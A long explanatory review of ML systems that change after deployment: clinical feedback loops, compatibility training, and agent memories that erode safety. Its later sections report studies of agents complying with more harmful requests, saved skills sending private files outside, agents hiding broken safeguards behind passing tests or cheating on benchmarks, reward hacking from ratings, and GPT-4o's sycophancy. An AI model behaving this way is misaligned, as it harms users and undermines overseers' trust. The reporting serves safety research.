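One objection is that human experts change their minds too, and that doctors follow revised guidelines without knowing the reason for each revision. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about why her advice has changed, is less sensitive to small changes in what she knows, and affects fewer patients. This reply is weaker for guidelines, which also affect many patients. But Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes can cause problems anywhere, citing the confusion among health workers when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

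Good release notes may not solve the problem. Hatherley considers "update cards" that list changes in a model's performance, training data and known weaknesses, but objects that they would be impractical for a system that changes every other day, too general to help with a particular patient, and one more thing for a busy doctor to read.

These objections are weaker when someone can state the change in one line. A note telling the alert team that amiodarone's code was now 7099 could have prevented three years of missing reminders. After retraining, though, the maker has to discover what changed before it can write the note, and it may not think to check the right group. Srivastava and colleagues showed this with a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They retrained it on additional data in which many reviews of comedies were mislabeled. At some noise levels, accuracy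 rose for both positive and negative reviews but fell for reviews of comedies, so a maker who checked only the two classes would have reported an improvement.

Users may not need to know why a system changed if they know where it is now unreliable. Marvin's users recovered by learning where it failed, without an explanation. This suggests that a note naming the affected patients could provide much of what Hatherley wants, although no group in the game received one.

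### Training for compatibility

Another reply is to train the new version so that it makes fewer new errors. Training normally reduces a loss, L, which is high when the model gives a wrong answer with confidence. Bansal and colleagues add an extra penalty on every case that the old version got right:

loss for a case = L × (1 + λ) if the old version was right, and L if it was wrong

The developer chooses λ. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose for simplicity that each error has a loss of 1. The old version's total is then 100, and the new version's is 80 + 30λ, because each of its 30 new errors adds a penalty of λ. If λ is greater than two-thirds, the new total exceeds 100, so training would favour the old version over this update and move towards an update that introduces fewer new errors.

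Bansal and colleagues tested this penalty on models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Without it, the updated models got between 40% and 76% of the old models' correct cases right. A moderate penalty raised that share with little loss of performance. A heavy penalty reduced performance noticeably, because the model had to leave some old errors uncorrected to avoid new ones.

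Developers can also keep the old system and combine its output with the new one's. Irankhah and Arif tried this with the keyword search and a neural retriever on 3,452 general-knowledge questions, still using only ten passages for each. Combining them reduced the number of broken questions from 97 to 23, but also reduced the number of repaired ones from 1,274 to 896, a loss of about five repairs for every new error avoided. On another collection, the same combination reduced new errors and improved the overall result, so the tradeoff depends on the task.

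Sheng and Lu tested a version that sends only high-risk questions back to the old model, and they present it as a proof of concept. It requires a reliable way to identify those questions, but the best warning sign varied between tasks.

Compatibility training therefore answers only part of Hatherley's argument. It reduces the number of unexpected changes but does not explain those that remain, and it can limit the improvements that justified the update. It also requires correct answers for the training cases. Hatherley notes that doctors have no agreed test for sepsis, so a maker can't always tell which of the old version's answers were right.

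Hatherley thinks that, until better methods exist, models simple enough for users to understand may often be the best choice in high-stakes settings. He argues that a slightly less accurate model could lead to better decisions if doctors can follow how it has changed. But someone still has to check readable rules. The lead-screening rule, for example, included a check for whether a two-year-old smoked, which anyone who opened the rule could have seen.

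## What happens when a system learns from outcomes it has influenced?

Once a system is in use, its outputs can change the data it later learns from, including the correct answers that retraining needs. This is called a feedback loop. Unlike dataset shift from outside causes, it can happen even if the hospital and its patients stay the same.

In outcome contamination, a correct warning prompts treatment that prevents the event, so the patient's record shows no event. In label feedback, people accept a wrong output, which is then used as a correct answer in the next round of training. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) draws a similar distinction between loops that obscure successful treatment and loops that make a prognosis self-fulfilling.

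### When treatment hides the risk

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 similar patients a year, each with a 40% risk of a complication without treatment and a 20% risk with it. Doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 30% according to a predictive model, and the model's maker retrains it each year on the previous year's records.

| Year | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
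| 0 | no model yet | no | 400 |
| 1 | 40% | yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | no | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | yes | 200 |

In year 2 the model predicts a 20% risk because one patient in five had the complication in year 1. That figure is accurate for treated patients, but doctors read it as the risk without treatment. They stop treating, and the risk returns to 40%. If the pattern continues, the hospital averages 300 complications a year, compared with 200 if the model had not been retrained.

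An ordinary test would favour the harmful update, because on held-out cases from year 1 the incumbent predicts twice as many complications as occurred, while the candidate predicts the exact number. Training on all past years doesn't solve the problem. The prediction would be 30% for year 2, which is not above the cut-off, and 33% for year 3, so treatment would still stop in year 2 and resume in year 3. Monitoring has the same weakness. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues warn in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* that an algorithm's effect on its own data can seriously bias estimates of how well it performs.

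Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain the problem in terms of causes. Before release, a patient's characteristics, X, affect the outcome, Y, only through the illness and usual care. Release adds a second path, from X to the prediction, from the prediction to treatment, and from treatment to Y. The two models therefore estimate different averages:

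first model, ρ₀: E[Y | X]

retrained model, ρ₁: E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)]

Here do(ρ₀) means that doctors receive the first model's predictions. The retrained model predicts what happens while ρ₀ is in use, but installing the new model takes ρ₀ out of use.

A model can learn a misleading relationship from outcomes that an earlier model influenced. In an example from Liley and colleagues, a model finds that a certain drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take patients off it. The next model is trained on data from these patients, whose records listed the drug when they were scored, before doctors stopped it. Most of them stayed out of hospital, so the new model underestimates the drug's danger.

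The predictions need not swing forever. Suppose doctors adjust the treatment to the prediction, so that a predicted risk of p lowers the true risk by 0.2p. Each prediction then determines the next:

next prediction = 0.4 − 0.2 × current prediction

Starting from 40%, the predictions go to 32%, 33.6% and 33.3%, then barely change. The model now correctly predicts the effect of its own use. Liley and colleagues prove that predictions settle like this if treatment and risk respond gently enough. If the response at the settling point is too steep (a slope of −1 or below), the predictions end up alternating between two values, unless they started exactly at that point. The proof assumes smooth responses, so it does not strictly cover a sharp 30% cut-off, but the table shows the same alternation.

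A stable model can still lead to poor care. At 33.3%, every new version is accurate, yet 333 patients in 1,000 have a complication that full treatment would have limited to 200. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting models can score worse once doctors act on the predictions, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

The analysis assumes that each round brings new patients, that the underlying illness stays the same, and that each model learns only from the latest round. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the mechanism requires only that a prediction changes care and that a later model is trained on the results as if the prediction had not changed it.

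### How much damage could retraining do?

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the problem with records of 130,000 intensive-care patients from two hospital systems, in New York and Boston. They varied the share of a model's correct warnings that led staff to prevent the predicted event. For each prevented death, they changed the recorded outcome to survival and left the rest of the record unchanged. They also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly judged safe were harmed by neglect.

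The main experiment split the Boston data into ten periods. It trained a model on one period to predict death, simulated the model's use in the next, then retrained it, and repeated this through the last period. Each version was set to catch 90% of deaths, so any damage to its performance had to appear as more false alarms.

| Correct warnings that prevented a death | Average specificity over all versions |
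|---|---|
| none | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.41 |

Much of the decline in performance came with the first retraining. When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 and AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Among 1,000 survivors, that would mean 730 false alarms instead of 560. Performance roughly levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining.

The simulated neglect may partly explain the odd result that going from no prevented deaths to 5% did more damage than going from 5% to 50%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 die, preventing 5% of the correctly predicted deaths changes four or five labels, and neglecting 1% of the correctly cleared patients changes about four more. The drop at 5% may therefore reflect the harm the model is assumed to cause almost as much as the deaths it helps prevent.

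The size of the loss also depended on the setting. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), retraining the model once reduced its specificity by between 9% and 39% in relative terms. The largest loss was the fall from 0.44 to 0.27. Vaid and colleagues therefore advise developers to simulate their updating plan at each hospital before using it there.

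Using one model can contaminate the data that a new model learns from, even before the new model is used. In a second experiment, a model that predicted kidney injury helped staff prevent some of the deaths from kidney injury. The researchers then trained a new model to predict death from the resulting records. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented an injury, the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. A developer could not explain this drop from the new model's history alone.

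Vaid and colleagues argue that models which diagnose a present condition avoid this problem, because later treatment cannot change what a patient had when the sample was taken. The thyroid system is one of these models, but when retrained it can still learn from false diagnoses in the records.

University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports the researchers' main recommendation, which is that hospitals promptly start recording when staff act on a prediction. They also want government agencies to issue guidelines. The tracking requirement would be a considerable burden, because the researchers say hospitals would have to stop using a model until they had a way to track its influence.

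Tracking how staff respond to predictions also does not repair the data by itself. When Vaid and colleagues gave the model an extra input showing whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction, it relied on that input too heavily and did worse on later patients. And if doctors treat everyone in a high-risk group, even perfect records cannot show what would have happened to those patients without treatment.

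### A model in use on hospital wards

Simulations have to assume how often a warning saves someone. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues tried to measure this for CHARTwatch, a model that predicts which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. The hospital has used the model since October 2020 and wanted to know whether retraining it would be safe.

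The researchers surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to order tests, start treatment or take other action after alerts they agreed with. Alerts contaminate outcome data only by changing care, so those that doctors ignore have no effect and those they expected may have little.

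The researchers then retrained models under a range of assumptions informed by these reviews. The assumption closest to their observations was that an alert saves about 10% of the patients it correctly identifies. They estimate that contamination lowers CHARTwatch's AUROC by less than 2% in any single retraining, but that the losses add up over repeated updates.

Contamination therefore appears to have a small effect on this model. The estimated loss is far below the first-round loss in the main simulation by Vaid and colleagues, even though the researchers assumed a higher rate of prevented events. But the study is a poster about one hospital, and 100 alerts are too few to estimate precisely how often a warning changes an outcome. The researchers also estimated the loss from retraining experiments, so nobody has yet observed it in a retrained CHARTwatch on the wards.

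Colacci and colleagues tested one remedy, removing patients from the retraining data if they had an alert but no bad outcome. They found that this may help, but the treatment example shows a serious drawback. In year 1, 200 of the 1,000 treated patients had a complication and 800 did not. Removing the 800 leaves only patients who had the complication, so a model would learn a risk of 100%.

AUROC can miss this exaggeration, so a hospital that tried this remedy would also need to check calibration. Removing all 1,000 patients avoids the exaggeration but leaves no evidence about the group that most needs an accurate prediction. Vaid and colleagues add that a hospital may have to exclude every patient with a positive prediction unless it has recorded which predictions staff acted on.

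### Estimating the risk without treatment

A more direct remedy is to make no predictions for one group of patients. Liley and colleagues point out that outcomes in a randomly chosen hold-out group give an unbiased estimate of what happens without the model's influence. These patients still receive usual care but lose any benefit from the prediction.

In the example, if the hospital holds out 100 of its 1,000 patients, about 40 of them will have the complication instead of 20. The estimated risk will have a margin of error of about ten points, so if the true risk is 40%, the estimate could fall anywhere from 30% to 50%. Holding out only 25 patients reduces the expected harm to five extra complications, but the estimate could then fall anywhere between about 20% and 60%, which is too wide a range for doctors to judge whether the risk is above their cut-off.

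Withholding a model's advice from a group of patients is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the advice helps. Once there is good evidence that it does, the hospital is withholding useful advice from some patients for the sake of later ones. Better statistical methods could reduce the number of patients needed. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2026) studies how to evaluate a model with data from both arms of a randomised trial, since using the untreated arm alone wastes much of the evidence. Combining the scores from the two arms without correcting for the treatment gives a biased result, so the method has to include that correction.

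Researchers can also try to model the treatment's effect without a holdout group. This requires data on who received treatment and why, and it works only if the treated patients can be compared with similar untreated ones. The 30% cut-off makes some of these comparisons possible. Patients with predicted risks of 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but doctors treat only those at 31%, so a difference in their outcomes suggests what the treatment does.

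Updates complicate the comparison because one patient's outcome can change the model and therefore the next patient's treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes to account for this by comparing patients according to the risks that each version of the model would have assigned them. The method assumes that neither patients nor clinicians can manipulate the model's inputs to get the treatment they want. It estimates the effect of recommending a treatment, which is weaker than the effect of receiving it if some doctors ignore the advice. Results from patients near the cut-off for recommending treatment also provide little evidence about patients at the highest risk.

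After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from someone they expect not to recover. Nobody can then find out whether the patient would have recovered, and sometimes no comparable patient exists. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates of the chance of recovery in place of the missing outcomes. Models that performed similarly on patients with known outcomes gave very different predictions for those whose outcomes were missing, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the disagreement. Bringing a model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate on patients with known outcomes. The experts may also be wrong, and nobody can check their estimates against the missing outcomes.

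Another approach, from Liley and colleagues, is to keep the old model running and add the new one to it. In the example, doctors would still treat patients because of the original 40% prediction, and they would read the new 20% as the risk remaining after treatment. No patient would lose treatment because it had worked. But the hospital would have to run every earlier version, each new one could prompt more treatment, and in some of Liley and colleagues' calculations the predictions became chaotic. The proposal comes from a part of the preprint that was not peer reviewed.

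### When a wrong output becomes the correct answer

If the biotin patient's doctors had never discovered their mistake, a thyroid system that later learned from his record would have treated the false diagnosis as correct.

Suppose each version of a diagnostic system tests 1,000 new patients, of whom 100 are ill. The first version identifies all 100 but also flags 90 of the 900 healthy people, or 10%. Doctors accept every diagnosis, so the records show 190 ill patients. The second version learns to reproduce those records, and its maker again allows a 10% false-positive rate, measured against the records.

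| Version | Healthy people flagged | True false-positive rate | Rate the maker measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 171 | 19% | 10% |
| 3 | 244 | 27% | 10% |

The system looks stable to its maker while the number of false alarms nearly triples. The example is a worst case, because it assumes that doctors never object and that each version learns every earlier mistake perfectly.

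Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop with intensive-care records. They found that if clinicians fully trust the model, the false-positive rate keeps growing with each update. In their example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient is dying, doctors move the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies earlier than necessary, so the record appears to confirm the prediction.

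Two years later, the same group examined the causes in more detail in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). They used about 31,000 intensive-care records to train models to predict death within 48 hours. They trained the first version on three years of data, then updated it every year and tested each version on the following year's patients. Most of their experiments assumed that every false positive became a recorded death. They excluded cases in which a correct warning prevented a death, so their results concern label feedback alone.

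The threshold for raising an alarm had a large effect. Choosing it to maximise the first version's F1 score produced a false-positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, gave a slightly lower F1 at first but better performance after several years of updates. However, with a stricter threshold, the system misses more patients who are in danger.

Human correction helped more than a stricter threshold did. One model had a 20% false-positive rate, with a random half of its errors corrected, while another had a 10% rate and no corrections. Both initially added about the same number of false labels, but the corrected model deteriorated less. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, while random correction also removes some of the confident ones. Doctors who occasionally disagree with a system therefore protect its later versions as well as the current patient.

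More complex models deteriorated more when many labels were false. With a false-positive rate of 20%, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple model because it could fit the false labels more closely. Without the feedback loop, the large network did better once it had enough data. A developer who tests only on clean data could therefore choose the model that will deteriorate most in use.

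When Adam and colleagues kept all the old training data, frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones. But frequent updates made performance noticeably worse when the researchers discarded older records, because false labels soon made up a larger share of the remaining data.

The false labels are hard to find afterwards. On a set of credit records, none of the three detection methods the researchers tried did better than chance. On the intensive-care data, the most effective remedy was to drop every patient the model had flagged. This also discards the patients it flagged correctly, so later versions learn about high-risk patients mainly from the ones that earlier versions missed.

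Asking doctors to check the labels later may not work either, because the prediction may already have influenced their opinion. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a doctor's view before and after she sees the prediction, but only for a random sample of patients because this takes staff time.

An opposite error can leave no label. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) discusses outcomes that hospitals observe only in patients an earlier decision selected for follow-up. In the thyroid example, a laboratory that measures free T4 only when TSH is abnormal would miss patient F's low T4. Retraining on its records could not correct this error, because the records would contain no sign of it.

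### When does label feedback stay within limits?

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied models that learn from a growing mixture of human labels and earlier models' outputs. They found that bias is amplified only up to a limit if the model is consistently calibrated, meaning that the bias in its outputs stays close to the bias in its training data at every round.

Suppose each round adds k human labels and m model labels, and each model increases the bias in its training data by at most δ. The new human labels keep pulling the data back towards their original bias. The two forces balance when the model's bias exceeds the original by

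δ × (m + k) / k

If δ is 2 percentage points and the dataset gains one human label for every four model labels, the bias can grow by at most 10 points. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit. A steady supply of independent labels is therefore worth paying for even when the model seems accurate.

Consistent calibration is most likely when a model's outputs resemble random samples from its training data. Suppose 70% of patients with a borderline test result have a diagnosis of mild hypothyroidism, and nothing else in the records distinguishes them from the other 30%. A model that always gives the most common answer will diagnose every patient in the group with hypothyroidism, adding 30 percentage points of bias in one step, while a model that gives the diagnosis to a random 70% adds none.

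The second model keeps the overall proportion right but is less accurate for individuals. Always giving the common answer is right 70% of the time, while random answers in the same proportions are right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A laboratory can't reasonably send out random diagnoses to protect its training data, but it could report the 70% probability and leave the case unlabelled until a doctor diagnoses it independently.

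## Can learning from ordinary use make a system less safe?

A system can become less safe even when it learns only from tasks that went well. Suppose a laboratory hands its thyroid reports to a language-model agent that writes notes as it works. Nobody attacks the agent or gives it false information. Its notes could still change its behaviour for the worse in several ways:

- The notes explain how to get reports out but hardly ever when to hold one back, because routine work rarely calls for it. The agent becomes readier to act.
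- A doctor once told the agent to release a result without her signature, because she had already checked the numbers by phone. The note says only "release urgent results without a signature", which leaves out the condition that made this safe.
- Doctors give high ratings to quick, reassuring reports, so the agent starts to treat reassurance as its job.

Researchers have tested all three mechanisms on language-model agents. The third also appeared in a ChatGPT update that OpenAI had to withdraw in April 2025.

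### Experience that favours action

Zhao and colleagues tested whether lessons from harmless tasks make agents more willing to carry out harmful ones. For web agents, they filled the memory with workflows from the WebArena tasks, froze it, and gave the agents harmful requests from two benchmarks. BrowserART has 100 requests, including click fraud and fake identities, and the web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657 test cases. For agents in a simulated household, they took workflows from 269 harmless chores and tested the agents on 269 hazardous ones from SafeAgentBench.

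The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each agent carried out, before and after it received the workflows.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 57% → 64% | 21% → 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 35% → 38% | 30% → 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 40% → 43% | 25% → 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 46% → 51% | 25% → 29% |
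| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 52% → 54% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56% → 58% | 20% → 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 57% → 58% | 16% → 21% |

Claude's increase on BrowserART amounts to six tasks and could be chance on its own, but the rate rose in all 21 comparisons, which is hard to explain by chance.

A longer prompt might have caused the change, because models can follow their instructions less reliably when given more text. The researchers tested this with ReasoningBank, the memory that adds lessons as the agent works, by removing the lessons and having GPT-4o pad the agent's standing instructions until the prompt was as long as before. On BrowserART, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful tasks with no lessons, 51% with lessons and 38% with padding. Across the five models in this test, lessons raised the rate by 5 to 16 percentage points and padding by 0 to 3.

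The content of the lessons therefore matters, and their length explains little. But the padding mostly repeated what the agent already knew, so the control doesn't show whether lessons about completing tasks are especially harmful or other new advice would have a similar effect.

Individual cases suggest that lessons about completing tasks contribute to unsafe behavior. One lesson the household agent used was to find and activate key components, such as lighting, which is sensible when looking for an object in a dark room. When the agent was later asked to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet, it cited the lesson and planned to do so.

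Annotators read the cases in which lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and attributed most of them to advice of this kind or to general routines such as "open, then place". In the household tests, though, they attributed between 18% and 39% of each model's cases to formatting. Formatting errors had previously stopped the agent from completing the task, and the lessons had mainly helped it lay out its plan properly. In these cases the agent had become more competent rather than less cautious, so the rates in the table overstate the loss of caution.

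Agents became less safe when they retrieved more lessons at once, and their safety did not recover with time. In a run of more than 800 steps, the share of harmful tasks that Qwen3-32B carried out rose slowly, from about 52% to just over 55%. Every lesson came from a harmless task, so a developer who screened the tasks for harmful content would have found nothing to remove.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, report a much larger change in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on the software faults in SWE-Bench-Verified for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. With these strategies in its prompt, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

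The share of requests for which the agent successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, a smaller change than the fall in refusals. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in usable harmful code. These results come from one agent with one model, so they can't show how large the effect usually is.

Both studies used models that now have successors, and both relied heavily on automated judges. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge their safety tests and report that its verdicts closely matched people's. A judge that is equally strict before and after the lessons can't create an increase by itself, but it could if the lessons changed the style of the answers and the new style affected its verdicts.

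### Losing the condition that made a procedure safe

The agent made the error when it wrote the note about unsigned results. The doctor had given permission for one result that she had checked, and the agent extended that permission to every urgent result. Chen and colleagues describe this pattern, in which harmless information becomes unsafe as it gains influence.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied this problem in the skills that agents save and reuse. In their opening example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares work. The script sends local configuration files, which often contain passwords, to a team server. The user asks the agent to save this setup as the standard. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard hooks on a new copy of the project, and the agent installs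 a script that sends the private files to an outside address. The agent handles the same request safely when it doesn't have the saved skill.

The researchers built their tests around three distinctions that an update can fail to preserve:

| What the skill keeps | What the update loses | What can happen in a later harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| a label such as "monitoring" or "setup", attached to a harmful procedure | the ordinary meaning of the label | a request for monitoring sets off the harmful procedure |
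| a template for a job such as reporting or synchronising files | the limits on which data it may use, where they may go and what permissions it needs | the agent collects or shares more than the job requires |
| a complete chain that collects, processes and sends data | the fact that many tasks need only part of the chain | the agent sends out data that should have stayed on the computer |

Each of the 25 test sequences contained nine harmful and nine harmless tasks in alternating blocks of three, and the agent's skills were updated after each block. Three harmless tasks followed in a new session. Only the skills carried over, so any new harm had to come from them. The researchers tested 21 combinations of four agents and several methods of updating skills.

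Agents in all 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and agents in 15 of them caused harm in the new session. On average, agents did something harmful in 13.1% of the new session's tasks without being asked. The updates also helped agents complete more of the harmless learning tasks in 15 combinations, so a developer who chose an update method by its usefulness alone could easily pick a dangerous one.

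When the researchers replaced the harmful learning tasks with harmless ones, the rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Harm in this test therefore came mainly from earlier harmful requests that the agent had carried out. A deployed agent may well receive such requests, but the 13.1% doesn't estimate how often the problem would arise in practice, because the researchers searched for types of task that produced the failure and built the benchmark from them. All 21 combinations also used the same underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7.

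The figure of 1.5% is compatible with the clear loss of safety that Zhao and colleagues found after harmless tasks alone, because the two groups measured different things. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents harmful requests after the learning stage, while Mao and colleagues gave theirs harmless ones. An agent that has learned only from harmless work may rarely do harm unprompted and still be more likely to do it when someone asks.

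Agents can also apply a harmless request outside the situation it was meant for. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents asked to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking first. A request to be kind led them to endorse incorrect work. After a legitimate repair to a software test, agents hid broken safeguards behind tests that passed. Some failures arose when the agent wrote the memory and others when it acted on it, so an accurate memory may not prevent failure if the agent ignores the limits recorded in it.

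More capable models also had this problem. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, the stronger Claude models cheated more when they had memory. The experiments covered mostly one family of models and used fairly short scenarios designed to reveal harm, so they show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is.

### When a good rating becomes the goal

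An agent's memory often records what the agent did on each task and how people responded. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent whose records link refunds with high ratings, so it begins to offer refunds to customers who have not asked for them. This pleases the customers, as the company wanted, but the company did not intend the agent to give away money to do it.

The medical example is more serious. The agent's records show that reassurance and breathing exercises worked well for earlier patients. When a new patient says he has been shot, the agent again offers reassurance and suggests deep breathing. This is a form of reward hacking, like the unnecessary questions that Cursor's model learned to ask, but the agent picks up the shortcut from its memory, without any change to its weights.

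The researchers wrote 40 such cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case paired a history of actions and feedback with a new request for which the usual action was wrong. They tested seven models, and both a language model and a person judged the answers. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the misleading history in more than 60% of cases. Without the history, no model gave an unsafe answer.

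The comparison is convincing evidence that the histories caused the errors. But the researchers wrote the histories to contain a misleading pattern, and real records may contain fewer such patterns or more examples that contradict them. The cases show how models respond to a misleading record, but they don't measure how often an agent would build one for itself.

In a second experiment, a customer-service agent built up its record over 100 rounds of simulated conversations, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The experiment used only ten requests per test and covered one agent in one setting. But a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, because the experience that changed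 the agent's behaviour had not happened yet.

Choosing an agent's workflow by its score can have the same effect. Shao and colleagues let a program revise a coding workflow 20 times and kept the version that did best on ordinary programming problems. That version wrote three answers and selected one. Although this procedure looks harmless, the refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In one case, the selection step chose a working version of a harmful program over a simulation of it because the working version was more detailed. More detail usually improves a programming answer, but the score didn't account for cases where it makes the answer worse.

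### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned from an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, how ratings can mislead. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice.

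OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

An invented example shows how an extra signal can change the result. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one:

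| Answer | Main signal | User rating | Main signal alone | 60% main signal, 40% rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The main signal still rewards honesty as strongly as before, but it now has too little weight to decide the outcome. OpenAI similarly believed, in its early assessment, that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company also saw some cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

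The update passed most of its tests before release, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests focused on harm that a malicious user might cause. In an A/B test, a small group of users seemed to like the new version, but this was weak reassurance because such tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used as a reward in training.

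Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, relying on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, and to explain small updates more fully. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

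The episode is stronger evidence than a simulation in that it involved a widely used product and real ratings. But the explanation comes from OpenAI, and the update combined several changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. People at OpenAI also designed and approved the update and could have stopped it, whereas an agent that writes its own memory may adopt a similar shortcut without anyone deciding to release it.

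### Restoring caution without refusing everything

If memories of completed tasks make an agent too ready to act, memories of refusals might balance them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by mixing 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience and controlling what the agents stored about them. Stored refusals kept the rate of harmful behaviour down, even when the agents also had memories of carrying out harmful tasks. But the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, which suggests they had begun to refuse those too.

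A stored refusal can lose the conditions that limit it, just as a stored procedure can. If the laboratory's agent notes "never release a result without a signature", it may hold back an urgent result that a doctor has already confirmed by phone. *Membrane* (2026) proposes a memory designed to avoid this. For each harmful request, the system considers a similar-looking harmless one and stores the conditions under which the agent should help. The laboratory's note would then include the exception for urgent results confirmed by phone.

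A simpler remedy is to tell the agent that its memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. When Shao and colleagues added this instruction, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe answers in the constructed cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The warning takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including, but it restored only part of the safety the agents had lost.

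Changing the memories themselves may work better. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that combining outside information with a memory-correction tool clearly outperformed safety instructions in the prompt. But its tests used memories that already contained misleading or biased material, so the result may not apply to memories that are accurate but incomplete. *TAME* (2026) provides a benchmark for how an agent's safety, privacy and fairness change during harmless tasks, and reports that existing methods still struggle to keep an agent both useful and trustworthy.

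Mao and colleagues tested a method called SafeEvolve, which checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent uses it. One language model marks unsafe passages, and another may delete or narrow them but not add text. SafeEvolve retires skills that keep leading to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a set of harmless tasks. The researchers also tested a version of the same controls that judged skills only by their usefulness.

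The percentages they report correspond to these numbers of tasks, out of 150 harmless tasks in new sessions:

| Control on skills | Tasks in which the agent retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 32 | 80 |
| Usefulness only | 46 | 12 | 108 |
| SafeEvolve | 13 | 6 | 61 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 17 | 8 | 78 |

SafeEvolve reduced harm the most, but its agents completed 19 fewer tasks than agents with no controls. SafeEvolve-UP avoided nearly all of that loss. The version that ignored safety still prevented 20 of the 32 harmful outcomes and completed by far the most tasks, perhaps because steps that a task does not need are often harmful as well.

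The differences among 6, 8 and 12 harmful outcomes could be due to chance, so the safety checks may have prevented little harm beyond what the usefulness checks did. The safety checks had a much clearer effect on retrieval. Agents whose skills were checked only for usefulness still retrieved an unsafe skill in 46 tasks, and each retrieval gave the agent another opportunity to follow it.

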